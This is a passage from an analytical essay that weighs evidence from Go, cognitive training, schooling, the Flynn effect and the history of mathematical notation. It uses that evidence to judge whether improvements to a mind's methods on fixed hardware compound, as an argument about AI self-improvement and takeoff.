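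But this finding concerns differences between people and does not show a limit on how much practice can help. If everyone in a group practised for exactly 500 hours and became ten times better, practice would explain none of the differences within the group, because everyone did the same amount, yet it would have produced the whole improvement. Faloon's rise from 7 to 79 therefore tells us more about what fixed hardware can do than the share of differences that practice explains.

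### A plateau in professional Go

Memory competitors have kept finding better methods, but professional Go players seem to have gone decades without finding any. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They judged each move using KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's actual move. If the chances were 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the player's, for example, the player's move lost 3 percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

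The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, even though they had strong competition and detailed records of past games. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and over the next year or so other superhuman programs became available. The quality of professionals' moves then rose sharply.

Players also became more willing to try something new. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence of play differ from every earlier game in their data. After 2016, these new moves began to come earlier, and they were also much better. Before the programs arrived, a new move scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, so professionals had apparently been right to distrust most of their new ideas. Afterwards, the gap was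 only about 0.09 points.

An obvious alternative is that players simply memorised what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved anyway.
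- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, and dated them just before the programs appeared. If people had copied their new moves from such games, those moves should no longer have counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

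These tests make it unlikely that players only copied whole sequences, but they do less to rule out smaller kinds of copying. A player can memorise a corner pattern and use it in an otherwise new game, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be another program's recommendation. The study also has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, though the timing of the improvement makes some effect of AI very likely.

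Even if players did copy many of these patterns, their brains had been able to use them all along, so the plateau between 1950 and 2016 was at least partly due to a shortage of ideas. It may have lasted so long partly because Go gives poor feedback. A memory competitor who tries a new code can see within days whether her times improve, but a Go player who tries a new opening move learns only whether he won, perhaps more than a hundred moves later, against an opponent with similar beliefs about good play. Shin and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that experts often stay with a familiar solution when a better one exists.

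Go players got past a long plateau, so a long plateau in AI is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it may seem, especially in work where it is hard to tell good ideas from bad ones. But the players got their new ideas from programs that had played far more games than any person could, on a great deal of additional hardware. An AI system that improves only its own software would have to find such ideas with the chips it already has.

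## Whether schooling and training raised general ability

Steve Faloon's practice with digits did not improve his memory for letters. A takeoff needs gains that spread to problems nobody practised, above all to finding the next improvement. Psychologists have looked for such gains in training programmes of a few weeks and in years of schooling. They usually measure these gains with IQ tests, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

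### Transfer and how to measure it

Psychologists call it transfer when practice at one task improves performance on another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, which is between closely related tasks such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, which is between loosely related tasks such as algebra and Chinese.

Far transfer should be rare if a skill carries over only to the extent that two tasks have elements in common. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), trace this argument to Thorndike and Woodworth, who made it in 1901. Calculus, for example, shares a lot with analytic geometry but almost nothing with Latin sentence structure.

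Testing for transfer requires a good control group, because people tend to score higher the second time they take a test. They may also try harder if they believe training has made them sharper. Suppose a trained group's average IQ score rises from 100 to 106. A passive control group, which is given no task between the two tests, rises to 103, so practice with the test explains half the gain. An active control group, which spends the same hours on another demanding task and expects it to help, rises to 105, so the training itself added only one of the six points.

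The active control group's task has to be demanding. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that found medium to large benefits from memory training in older adults, but its control participants often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another study used the same training but gave its controls a difficult visual search task, and it found no far transfer.

### Working-memory training

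People doing mental multiplication lose partial results from small short-term stores, which are part of working memory. People with more working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence. If the size of working memory limits their reasoning, training that enlarged it should improve reasoning of every kind.

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that such training worked. Their participants practised a task called the dual n-back, in which a square appears at changing positions on a screen while a voice reads out letters. With n at 2, they had to notice whenever the position or the letter matched the one two steps earlier, and the program raised n as they improved. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, four groups trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Afterwards, they had gained more on a test of fluid intelligence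 than the control groups, although all the control groups were passive. Training explained about 7% of the variance in scores.

*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) reports an attempt to repeat the result with better controls. One group of young adults did 20 sessions of the dual n-back, an active control group did 20 sessions of an object-tracking task, and a third group did no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own task and kept the gain for at least six months. Neither improved on any other test, including other tests of working memory, so the training apparently had not increased working memory capacity.

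In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives their average effects in standard deviations:

- about 0.8 on the trained tasks
- about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks
- less than 0.1 on tests of other abilities

On the IQ scale, these would be gains of 12 points, 4.5 points and less than 1.5 points. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that n-back training alone had an effect on nonverbal ability of 0.26 against untreated controls and 0.15 against treated ones. Even the 0.15 is doubtful, because the five largest effects behind such averages came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell for no clear reason, by more than the trained group's scores rose.

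Sala and colleagues report that the typical training study had about 20 people in each group. With groups that small, a simple comparison of final scores is statistically significant only if the group averages differ by nearly 10 IQ points. If the true benefit were 4.5 points, a study would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies that find a significant benefit therefore usually overestimate it.

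Sala and colleagues also pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, which covered nearly 22,000 people and included training with video games, music and chess. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under 2 IQ points. When they kept only comparisons with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to favour positive results, far transfer fell to zero, but near transfer remained. Later work is consistent with these results. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found almost no far transfer in 50 studies of a commercial memory-training programme, and *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about training meant to improve sports performance.

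Some researchers dispute this. Jacky Au and colleagues compared studies that used active controls with studies that used passive ones and found no meaningful difference, which would suggest that expectations matter little. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. A group of 48 researchers argued in 2019 that programmes differ, so a pooled average may hide one that works. That is possible, but Gobet and Sala found that the results varied no more than chance would produce if every programme had the same effect on far transfer.

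They go too far, though, when they write that far-transfer effects "do not exist". Twenty sessions of 25 minutes come to a little over eight hours, while a school year has perhaps 900 hours of lessons. If a year of school raises IQ by two points, eight hours of equally effective training would raise it by about a fiftieth of a point, which no study could detect. The trials do rule out the idea behind brain training, that a short exercise aimed at the right bottleneck would improve all thinking at once, but they don't rule out slow gains from years of varied practice.

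### The ACTIVE trial

The longest follow-up of any such training comes from ACTIVE, a US trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 people aged 65 or older. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a passive control group. The trained groups had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) explains that people in the speed group had to identify an object in the centre of a screen while spotting another near the edge, and that the images appeared for shorter and shorter times.

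The immediate gains from cognitive training were mostly in the trained abilities. *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of people improved reliably after speed training, 74% after reasoning training and 26% after memory training. The speed and reasoning gains were still present ten years later.

The researchers then used insurance records to see which of 2,021 participants were diagnosed with dementia over 20 years. None of the three trained groups as a whole differed significantly from the controls. Some participants had also received booster sessions one and three years after the start. In the speed group, 105 of the 264 people with boosters (40%) were diagnosed, compared with 239 of 491 controls (49%), according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence*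 (2026). After adjustment for age, health and other factors, the rate of diagnosis was 25% lower in the group with boosters than in the controls (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%). Speed training without boosters made no difference.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent objected that these groups were not comparable. Only people who had completed at least eight sessions could get boosters, and people in poor health may have dropped out before then. The control group had no such requirement. He also noted that this was the only significant result among six comparisons. Its confidence interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while a standard correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01.

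Comparing only people who had completed enough speed training avoids the health problem, because they were randomly assigned to get boosters or not. Those who got boosters had a 19% lower rate of diagnosis than those who didn't. The interval runs from 34% lower to no difference, so the benefit may be real but the evidence is thin. Even if it is real, the benefit is slower decline in old age, whereas a takeoff would need a rise in general ability.

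### How much a year of school adds

People with more education have higher IQs, but that is partly because clever children stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combines studies that try to separate the effect of schooling from this selection. The studies cover more than 600,000 people and use three research designs.

| Design | Comparison | Gain per extra year |
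|---|---|---|
| Earlier ability | People with similar early test scores but different amounts of later education | 1.2 IQ points |
| Policy change | People whom a new law kept in school longer and people it did not affect | 2.1 IQ points |
| School-entry date | Children of nearly the same age who started school a year apart | 5.2 IQ points |

The comparison based on earlier ability is the easiest to doubt. An early test measures ability with some error, so two children with the same score may not be equally able. The more able child will tend to stay in education longer and score higher later, even if the extra education did nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) makes this criticism and raises the question of whether higher education increases intelligence at all.

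Changes in the law avoid this problem because pupils do not choose them. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with districts making the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a study of more than 100,000 men who took an intelligence test at 19, when they entered military service. Each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 points. This design mainly measures the effect on pupils who would otherwise have left early, and others might gain less.

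The school-entry design compares children born just before the cutoff date with those born just after it. The first group starts school a year earlier, so at the same age they have had an extra year of lessons. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of growing older. But the large average for this design is partly due to what the tests covered. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

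Two IQ points per year of schooling is a reasonable guess for the lasting effect. In the policy studies, the gain was about as large at age 71 as at 18. Correcting for unpublished results lowers the policy estimate to 1.4 points, but *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, which uses genetic differences linked to years of schooling as a natural experiment, gives an estimate of 2.4.

The effect of schooling is large compared with that of brain training, and it happens in an unaided mind. Caplan's observation that clever adults do not get cleverer doesn't cover this effect, because most people finish school before the ages he considers.

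### General ability or many separate skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use "general ability" to mean whatever the tests have in common. IQ can rise without a rise in general ability. A pupil who learns to read quickly, calculate and look for patterns in a series will do better on several parts of an IQ test, just as someone who learns five sports separately will do better in a pentathlon.

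Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine which of these things schooling does, because most of the studies they analyzed reported scores on separate tests and did not estimate general ability. They did find gains on every broad type of test, including reasoning tests that require no outside knowledge. But *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that school may also teach strategies and test-taking skills that help with such tests.

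Ritchie, Bates and Deary examined this question directly in Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at 70. A model in which education improved specific skills fitted the results better than one in which it raised general ability. The study covered only one group, and the later tests came more than 50 years after most of them had left school, but the result agrees with the training studies. If so, school raises IQ by teaching many skills that each transfer only to similar tasks.

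This distinction may matter less for takeoff than it seems, because someone who acquires enough separate skills can solve a wide range of problems whether or not their general ability has risen. But if the skills don't transfer far, each new kind of problem needs its own training, and improvement doesn't get easier as the skills accumulate.

### The Flynn effect

IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points a decade. The rise is not visible in individual scores because test publishers regularly reset the average to 100.

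A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 points over a century, or two standard deviations. If all of it were a gain in general ability, an average person at the start of the century would have been only as able as someone who scored 70 at its end, which is lower than about 98% of people. Hardly anyone believes that general ability was that low at the start of the century.

The pattern of the gains also suggests that they were narrower than a rise in general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) reports that gains were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence as on tests of knowledge and vocabulary. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) found that the largest gains on a children's test were not consistently on the parts most closely related to general ability.

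In several countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose at first, then declined among men born after 1975. One proposed explanation was that less intelligent parents were having more children. If so, brothers born several years apart would score about the same. Instead, they found that differences between brothers accounted for the entire rise and fall, which points to changes in the environment, though their analysis does not identify which changes.

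Part of the fall in scores may come from the tests. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* links the Norwegian decline in arithmetic and vocabulary to digital calculation and to dated words in the test. A conscript who always calculates on his phone may be worse at arithmetic without it but no worse when he can use it. These causes can't fully explain the declines elsewhere, since *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that German pupils also became worse at reasoning with shapes.

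### How much of the rise was better hardware

Explanations of the Flynn effect include longer schooling, smaller families, familiarity with tests, better nutrition and less disease. If the last two are right, the gains may partly reflect better hardware, because a child who gets enough iodine or escapes serious infections may grow a better brain. *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence* (2024) notes that people also became taller and matured earlier, which suggests that their bodies were developing under better conditions.

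Nobody has measured the total biological share, but it can be estimated roughly. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that the introduction of iodised salt in the United States in the 1920s raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine, or nearly 4 points on average across the whole population. Places with enough iodine in the soil would have gained less.

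Height is a crude measure of nutrition and childhood disease together. The average height of European men rose by about 11 cm in a century, or roughly 1.6 standard deviations. Within a population, the correlation between height and IQ is at most about 0.2. If that correlation reflects only childhood conditions, the change in height corresponds to 1.6 × 0.2 × 15, or about 5 IQ points. Iodine and growth together then account for 9 of the 30 points.

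The estimate of 5 points could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It would be too high because some of the correlation comes from genes and family background, but too low if better nutrition also helps the brain without adding height, as it may. Lead probably changes the total little, because leaded petrol came into wide use after 1920 and later disappeared, so much of the gain from removing it reversed a loss from earlier in the same century. It seems reasonable to exclude between a quarter and a half of the Flynn effect from the record of improvement on fixed hardware, which leaves 15 to 22 points.

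Schooling could explain a large part of the remainder. American adults had about five more years of schooling at the end of the century than at the start, which would add 10 points at two points a year. But this assumes that the gains from successive years add up, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

### Whether one gain makes the next one larger

If schooling made people better at learning, each year of it should make the next year more productive. The three designs provide only weak evidence against this. Their estimates fall from 5.2 points for starting school earlier to 1.2 for staying in education longer, but the designs also differ in many other ways. In the policy studies, the gain per year was about 1.8 points when the extra schooling came at age 7 and 2.2 when it came at 19. The uncertainty is several times larger than that difference, so these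 studies are compatible with both growing and shrinking returns.

If ability helped people to gain more ability, children who started ahead would benefit most from school and pull further ahead. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention this possibility but cite one study in which weaker pupils gained more. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* (2017) used data from an online training programme and found that users with more education improved slightly more with practice. Weak feedback would produce this pattern, but people who learn easily also tend to stay in education, so the result may only reflect who went to university.

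William Dickens and Flynn proposed a stronger feedback in 2001. In their model, a child who reads a little better than others reads more, chooses more demanding company and later gets a more demanding job, all of which improve her abilities further. The effect grows when everyone around her improves too. A small outside push could therefore produce a large rise in IQ, much as a recursion factor of 0.8 turns a first gain of 2 points into 10. This could explain the observed rise, but nobody has measured the feedback directly. The model's recursion factor is also below 1, so the rise ends when the outside push ends.

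The history of test scores fits a limited improvement better than a process in which each gain leads to further gains. Each generation with higher scores taught the next one, ran its schools and studied how to improve them, yet the gains slowed and in some countries reversed. Long schooling has made people better at a wide range of mental tasks, but there is no evidence that it has made them better at finding further ways to improve their minds.

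Yudkowsky would expect this, since neither school nor brain training changes how a brain learns. The record is therefore weak evidence against an AI becoming generally more capable by redesigning its own learning method, and stronger evidence against it doing so by practising one task after another with the method it already has.

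## How much written notation added to calculation and reasoning

The IQ gains from schooling leave out most of what pupils learn to do with pencil and paper. If we count the mind and its tools as one system, written notation is the strongest case for large gains from better software. A good notation stores partial results, and the arrangement of its marks can show what to do next and whether a step was allowed, so the user has less to remember.

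Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, analysed this by splitting the multiplication of two digits into five steps. In 35 × 67, for example, someone has to multiply the 3 by the 6:

1. Find the rank of each digit. Both stand for tens.
2. Combine the ranks. Tens times tens gives hundreds.
3. Find the plain values, 3 and 6.
4. Multiply them to get 18.
5. Give the result its rank, which makes it 18 hundreds, or 1,800.

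In Hindu-Arabic numerals (the ordinary digits 0 to 9), a digit's position shows its rank, so steps 1, 2 and 5 happen on the page and only steps 3 and 4 happen in the head. The ancient Greeks had separate letters for units, tens and hundreds, and wrote 35 as λε and 67 as ξζ. Nothing in the shape of λ shows that it means three tens, so a Greek had to do all five steps mentally. The whole problem has four such products, so a Greek had to do 20 steps mentally, compared with 8 for someone using Hindu-Arabic numerals.

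Zhang and Norman developed the idea further in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), which examines how information on the page interacts with information in the head. Their count shows whether the work happens on the page or in the head, but it doesn't measure how long the work takes.

### Roman numerals and the counting board

Written Roman numerals look much worse for multiplication. To multiply XXXV by LXVII on paper, one can multiply each of the four symbols in the first number by each of the five in the second. For example, X times L is D, and V times V is XXV. The 20 products give 24 symbols in total: three Ds, five Cs, five Ls, eight Xs and three Vs. Exchanging two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L and so on takes eight more steps and gives MMCCCXXXXV, or 2,345.

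| Step | Hindu-Arabic | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 4 | 20 |
| Carries or exchanges | 2 | 8 |
| Other additions | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 28 |

A practised user would work out the row for X once and copy it twice, which cuts the Roman total to 18 steps plus the copying. So the Roman method takes two and a half to four times as many steps as the Hindu-Arabic one, but it requires much less memorization. A user of Hindu-Arabic numerals needs the whole multiplication table up to 9 × 9, while the only hard fact in the Roman table is that five fives are 25. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* (Lengnink and Schlimm, 2010) cites a 2008 study by Schlimm and Neth which showed that Roman numerals have no limitations in principle for basic arithmetic.

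The comparison is also unfair because the Romans didn't calculate this way. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, "no one performed arithmetic with Roman numerals". People moved counters on a board marked with lines for units, tens and hundreds, and wrote down the answer. Their methods of multiplication and long division were quite similar to modern ones. In Zhang and Norman's classification, the Roman counting board shows rank by position, as Hindu-Arabic numerals do. The Romans therefore already had the most useful feature of Hindu-Arabic numerals on their counting boards, though not in their writing.

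In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared the speed of written calculation with that of the modern abacus, a relative of the counting board. From the requirements for Japanese abacus licences in the 1950s, he estimated that holders of the lowest licence worked about 10% faster than people calculating by hand. A champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, adding 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds against 120.

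A Roman board with loose counters was probably slower than a modern abacus, but these figures still make it unlikely that written numerals sped up calculation much. Lengnink and Schlimm write that Roman numerals were replaced between 1200 and 1500, for reasons that are still largely unknown. Consistent with a small gain in speed, Nordhaus reports that Europeans kept using counting boards widely until the time of Napoleon.

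Written working can also be checked line by line, whereas someone who makes a mistake on a counting board has to start again, because each move destroys the previous position. The same written marks can be used both for calculating and for keeping records. But calculating with a pen required cheap paper, so even this modest gain came partly from new hardware.

### Turning multiplication into addition

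Logarithms, which the Scottish landowner John Napier published in 1614, saved time more directly. The idea is easiest to see with powers of 2. Since 8 is 2³ and 32 is 2⁵, their product is 2³⁺⁵, or 2⁸, which is 256. Anyone with a list of the powers of 2 can multiply 8 by 32 by adding 3 and 5. A logarithm is such an exponent, and a table of logarithms to base 10 gives the exponent for every number, not just for exact powers. For 35 × 67, the user would

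- look up the logarithm of 35, which is 1.54407,
- look up the logarithm of 67, which is 1.82607,
- add them to get 3.37014,
- find the number with that logarithm, which is 2,345.

For numbers this small, it's quicker to multiply. Nordhaus's standard hand calculator adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. If each look-up takes 15 seconds, which is a guess, the savings look like this:

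| Task with five-digit numbers | By hand | With a table | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 80 s | 52 s | 1.5 times |
| Multiply five numbers | 320 s | 118 s | 2.7 times |
| Take a cube root | perhaps 6 minutes | about 40 s | 9 times |

The figures for multiplying five numbers assume that the person rounds to five digits after each multiplication. The table also gives only about five correct digits, which was enough for most navigation but not for a bank's ledger. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace supposedly said that logarithms had doubled the life of astronomers by shortening their work. These estimates suggest about a twofold speedup for a mixture of tasks.

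A table of logarithms is a store of finished calculations. Napier spent about twenty years on his invention, and Henry Briggs, who computed the first large tables to base 10, spent several more. Everyone who bought a copy could reuse their work. The tables saved calculation time but filled a thick book, much as a program runs faster but uses more memory when it saves results it will need again.

### What machines added

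Nordhaus sets the speed of hand calculation at 1 in every century, so his figures don't show how much notation had contributed to it. They do show that any such contribution must be small compared with the effect of new hardware. In a test that the Burroughs company reported in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine did in one and a half minutes what took nine minutes by hand. The best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Growth in speed accelerated sharply around 1944, and by 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person. Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the record in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* and found that processors had improved about a hundredfold since 2000.

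Nordhaus notes that he doesn't adequately count the contribution of software, so nearly all of the 2 trillion comes from machines. No notation could have produced a comparable gain, because a person still has to write. Multiplying two five-digit numbers in the usual way means writing about 38 digits, including the answer. At two digits a second, this takes 19 of Nordhaus's 80 seconds. Someone who needed no time to think would therefore be only about four times as fast, or 16 times as fast if they wrote only the ten-digit answer.

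So the sceptics are right about the speed of arithmetic. Better methods made people perhaps two to ten times faster on fixed hardware, until the speed of the hand limited further gains. A computer's software may also reach such a limit, but we can't infer where from the human one.

### Calculating without the paper

Some people keep part of the gain even without paper or counters. In several Asian countries, children first learn to calculate on an abacus and then practise by moving the beads of an imagined one. The best win international calculation contests.

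People can usually keep only three or four objects in visual memory, so Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied how children in India could hold an image of an abacus in mind. They concluded that the children stored each column separately. Each column stands for one digit, so a three-digit number takes up three objects instead of a dozen or more beads. Talking at the same time badly disrupts ordinary mental arithmetic but has less effect on mental abacus users, whereas moving their hands disrupts them much more. They seem to do the arithmetic with a different part of the mind, one better suited to it.

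Champions may be unusual people, but *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of abacus training at a school for low-income children in Vadodara, India. The trial followed 204 children for three years from the start of second grade. Half had three hours of abacus lessons a week, and the other half spent the same time on additional standard mathematics lessons. At the end, the abacus group scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on an arithmetic test the researchers had designed, so the average child in that group did better than about 73% of the other children. On two standardised tests, which contained less arithmetic, the advantage was only 0.24 and 0.13 standard deviations.

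The abacus training had no lasting effect on spatial working memory, mental rotation or reasoning, which matches the results of brain training. The children had learned to make better use of abilities they already had. An analysis Barner and colleagues made after seeing the main result suggests that these abilities also limit how much children gain from the training. Children who started with above-average spatial memory for the group gained a lot, while the rest did no better than the controls.

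Part of the improvement appeared in the first year, when lessons mostly covered the physical abacus, so the mental image can't be the whole explanation. The benefit also takes time to appear. Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues (2018), in *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction*, found no significant advantage in calculation for first- and second-grade pupils.

### Does writing change reasoning?

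Many psychologists expected writing to have a far more general effect than the abacus. In the early 1930s, Alexander Luria gave people in Uzbekistan problems such as this: all bears on Nova Zembla are white, and my cousin saw a bear there, so what colour was it? People who couldn't read often refused to answer from the stated facts and said, for example, that they had never been there. *Situated learning and logic* (Kurvers, 2017) reports that 22.5% of non-readers' answers relied on the premises, compared with 100% of readers' answers. But Luria's readers had also had some schooling, so either literacy or schooling could have caused the difference.

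The Vai of Liberia made it possible to separate the two. They had invented their own script in the nineteenth century, and many of them learned it from friends or relatives without going to school. Scribner and Cole, in *Literacy without Schooling*, describe how they used this to test what reading does by itself. Their fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978, as Spinuzzi (2018) notes in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, a review of the book that came out of it in 1981. In their first experiment with such problems, Kurvers reports, people relied on the premises

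- 27% of the time if they could not read,
- 29% of the time if they could read only the Vai script,
- 50% of the time if they had learned to read at school.

School made a large difference, but reading the script made almost none. The book does report benefits on tasks similar to those the script required, such as combining separately spoken syllables into words. In another article, Scribner and Cole wrote that the evidence for certain cognitive skills depending on writing was frail. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's laboratory, LCHC, describes earlier findings that school itself teaches specific skills, which the Scottish data also suggested.

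The Vai study counts against the idea that storing words on a page is enough to make a person reason better. The Vai used their script mainly for letters and simple records, though, so the study doesn't show how a thousand years of libraries might affect reasoning. The notations that changed mathematics did more than store words, because they had rules for manipulating the symbols.

### Algebra and calculus

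In the ninth century, the Baghdad mathematician al-Khwarizmi wrote out solutions to problems such as "a square and ten of its roots equal thirty-nine" entirely in words. He halved the ten to get 5, multiplied that by itself to get 25, and added 39 to get 64. He then took the square root, 8, and subtracted the 5 to get the answer, 3. Readers had to work out for themselves which parts of the recipe were specific to this problem and which applied to every problem like it.

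In 1591, François Viète began using letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones. In modern symbols, al-Khwarizmi's problem is x² + 10x = 39, and any problem of the form x² + bx = c, with b and c positive, has the positive solution

x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2

In algebraic notation, one line can cover infinitely many problems. Each line must also follow from the one before by a permitted move, such as subtracting the same amount from both sides. A reader can check these moves without thinking about what x stands for, and so can follow an argument far too long to keep in mind.

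Still, the best algebra of the sixteenth century was done without Viète's letter notation. Italian mathematicians found a general method for solving cubic equations, which involve x³, and Gerolamo Cardano published it in 1545, mostly in words and abbreviations. Without the notation, it was harder to ask questions about formulas themselves, such as whether equations with x⁵ have a general solution of the same kind. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that they don't, and his proof is difficult to imagine in words.

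Calculus seems to offer a cleaner test, because two rival notations existed at the same time. Calculus deals with rates of change. Isaac Newton marked a rate with a dot over a letter, while Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote dy/dx for the rate at which y changes as x changes. Leibniz's symbols make some rules look obvious. If a car burns 0.08 litres per kilometre and drives 100 kilometres per hour, it burns 8 litres per hour, because the kilometres cancel. The general rule for such chains is

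dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx

and the two du's appear to cancel in the same way. By the modern definition, these expressions aren't fractions, but a user who treats them as fractions here gets the right result.

Historians now think the familiar story about British calculus is too simple. In that story, British mathematicians kept Newton's dots out of loyalty after he and Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus, and Britain fell a century behind. Niccolò Guicciardini's 1989 history of British calculus described an active field for much of the eighteenth century, with attempts at reform in several places before Charles Babbage and other Cambridge students founded the Analytical Society in 1812 to bring in Leibniz's notation. Judith Grabiner showed in 1997 that leading Continental mathematicians read and used the work of Colin Maclaurin, a Scottish follower of Newton.

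Britain fell behind the Continent in mathematics in the later eighteenth century, but notation was only one difference. British mathematicians preferred geometrical arguments, while the academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg paid people such as Euler and Lagrange to do research. Physicists still use Newton's dots for rates over time, but the dots were a real handicap in problems with several variables, since a dot doesn't show which variable is changing. Still, they are easy to translate into Leibniz's symbols, so they can't explain a century's lag. Britain more likely fell behind because it lacked the new mathematics that people on the Continent were writing in Leibniz's symbols.

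### Speed or new kinds of problem

Algebra and calculus let people solve problems that nobody could solve before, so a speed-up of two to ten times seems a poor summary of what they did. For such problems, the ratio of old time to new time has no meaning. Archimedes found the area under a parabola with an ingenious argument that worked for that curve. With calculus, a student can find the area under y = xⁿ between 0 and 1, for any positive whole number n, by the same short calculation, which gives 1/(n + 1).

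Faster hardware is a good substitute for notation when people want a number, but a poor one when they want a general result. A clerk who knew no calculus but could add a trillion times faster than normal could estimate the area under y = x² from 0 to 1 by cutting it into a billion thin strips and adding them up. He would get 0.333333, to as many digits as anyone needed. But he would have to start again for the next curve, and no number of such sums would prove that the area under y = xⁿ over the same interval is 1/(n + 1) for every positive n.

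The new kinds of problem people could solve seem a better measure of what notation added than speed, though a less exact one, because counting them requires deciding what makes two problems the same kind. It is also hard to separate the effect of notation from that of ideas. Calculus brought new notation and new ideas together, and Cardano's solution of the cubic shows that ideas sometimes come first. Improvements on fixed hardware can probably let a mind with tools do things it could not do before, though there is probably no natural unit for measuring that gain.

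### Whether one notation leads to the next

Unlike Faloon's method for digits, some of these inventions clearly helped people make further ones, and five major advances came within a hundred years. Simon Stevin promoted decimal fractions in Europe in a booklet of 1585, and Briggs's tables of logarithms depend on them. Viète's use of letters in algebra allowed Descartes to describe curves by equations in 1637, and Leibniz, who published his calculus in 1684, worked on curves described this way.

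The recursion factor may have been high during that century, but the dates alone can't establish it, because the number of educated people was also growing and printing spread each advance to more of them. Progress was slower in earlier centuries. Indian mathematicians had place-value numerals and rules for zero by the seventh century, nearly a thousand years before Stevin's booklet. Engelbart hoped to shorten such gaps by deliberately designing computer tools, but it's hard to plan a notation for problems nobody has thought of yet.

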